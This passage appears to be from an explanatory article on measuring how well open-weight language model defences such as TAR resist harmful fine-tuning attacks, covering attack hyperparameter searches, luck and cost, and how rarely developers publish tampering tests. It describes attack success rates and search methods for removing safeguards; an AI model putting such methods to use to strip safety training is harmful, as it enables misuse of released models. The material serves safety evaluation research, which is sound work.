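Optuna's trials are not independent, so the formula is only a guide. If 5% of settings succeed, there is a 60% chance that all ten of its initial random trials fail. Optuna can still do well afterwards if settings close to a successful one score slightly higher than the others. With a defence like TAR, which tended either to hold or to collapse, most failed trials would score about the same and give Optuna little information about where to search next. Optuna also receives no penalty for lost ability, so it may spend many trials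 on settings that break the model, which the limit then excludes.

### Luck and cost

The highest score rises with the number of trials, partly because a longer search finds better attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that one attack on TAR succeeded on 5% of harmful requests with one randomly chosen configuration, 12% with five, 19% with 20 and 26% with all 96. The attack counts as successful on a request if any configuration tried worked on it, and the researchers warn that a full search may overstate the strength of a single attack.

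Luck raises the highest score too, as it does when a tester keeps the best of many epochs. Suppose every setting has a true score of 0.60 and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best score would average 0.63 over 4 trials, 0.66 over 40 and 0.69 over 400. In a real search, the settings differ and few come close to the best, so luck adds less. Rerunning the winning settings with new seeds and new questions removes most of the increase due to luck.

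A damaged model can also meet the limit on lost ability by luck. Suppose a model starts at 40% on MMLU-Pro and an attack lowers its true accuracy to 34%, below the 36% minimum. On 560 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, so the model would still pass 16% of the time. On the 140 questions in the earlier version, it would pass 31% of the time. The more harmful settings often do more damage, so a search that keeps the most harmful trial tends to keep models that passed by luck.

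Searches of this size are practical for small models. In the earlier version, a 40-trial search took about three hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. At that rate, the eight searches on 21 models would take about 500 hours. The ninth attack also took about three hours, and the researchers did not run a search for it because it needed too much compute. They now estimate that it uses seven to eight times as much compute as one fine-tuning run. If it still takes three hours, one run takes about 24 minutes, a 40-trial search 16 hours and the whole benchmark about 2,700 hours.

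A recovery experiment on a model trained with filtered data would cost more because its attacks have to be long. At the $43 estimated earlier for a 10,000-step run on a model with 6.9 billion weights, 40 trials would cost about $1,700. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive and add that nobody yet knows in general which attack settings are necessary and which are redundant. Results from thousands of trials on many models, like those in TamperBench, could help identify the necessary ones.

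### Claimed and independently measured resistance

In their review, Casper and colleagues describe a gap between developers' claims that their methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples and outside researchers' measurements of resistance to several hundred steps. Small searches help to explain this gap. The review adds that methods that withstand more tend to make models lose a lot of general knowledge and fluency.

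Hossain and colleagues restate the claims as thousands or tens of thousands of steps rather than examples, which makes the gap look larger than the review's wording supports. The change of unit cannot explain the whole gap, though, because TAR's developers did claim resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. TamperBench is not a second source for the gap, since it cites the review, and Casper and Kellin Pelrine worked on both papers.

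Developers have good reason to search as hard as outsiders, because an attack found before release does less damage than one found afterwards. But the same team usually chooses both the defence and the attacks used to test it, and it can stop searching once the defence passes. Outside researchers start with a defence that has already passed and look for the settings its developers left out.

Search can improve defences too. Hossain and colleagues ran 30 trials over the training settings of two defences, Booster and a simplified version of TAR that simulates attacks of one step instead of 64. They scored each trial by how harmful the defended model became under the best attack they had found on the undefended model. This avoids a new attack search for every trial, but it tunes the defence against one fixed attack. A tester would have to search again on the finished model to learn whether the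 defence resists other attacks.

### How often developers publish such tests

In October 2025, Casper and colleagues selected the ten organisations that had released a model that year and whose language models had the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most downloaded 2025 model.

| Topic | Language models whose documents mention it |
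|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Tests under tampering | 1 of 10 |

The one exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss. None of the six image and video models in the review's other list had a published tampering test. Casper and colleagues stress that a topic missing from a report doesn't mean the developer ignored it, and they did not judge the quality of the developers' work. They suggest that developers may not use these techniques, may use them without documenting them, or may lack effective ones. They note that private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models.

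OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes the test on gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and compared it with other open and closed models. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level for biology. The test measures whether releasing the weights would add much danger to what other models already offered. It is not a recovery experiment, because it compares gpt-oss with a more capable model instead of one that never learned the subject. Its result can also go out of date as other models improve, whereas a control model stays the same.

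Thinking Machines Lab, which has released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, gives a more recent account of release testing in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company describes how it assessed Inkling and commits to robust safety testing because a release is irreversible. "Safety testing" can mean anything from asking a model harmful questions to searching for the best way to retrain it. Only tests that change the weights or activations belong in the review's count, and readers can judge how strong those tests are only if the developer also publishes the attack budget, the number of settings tried and the model's general ability afterwards.
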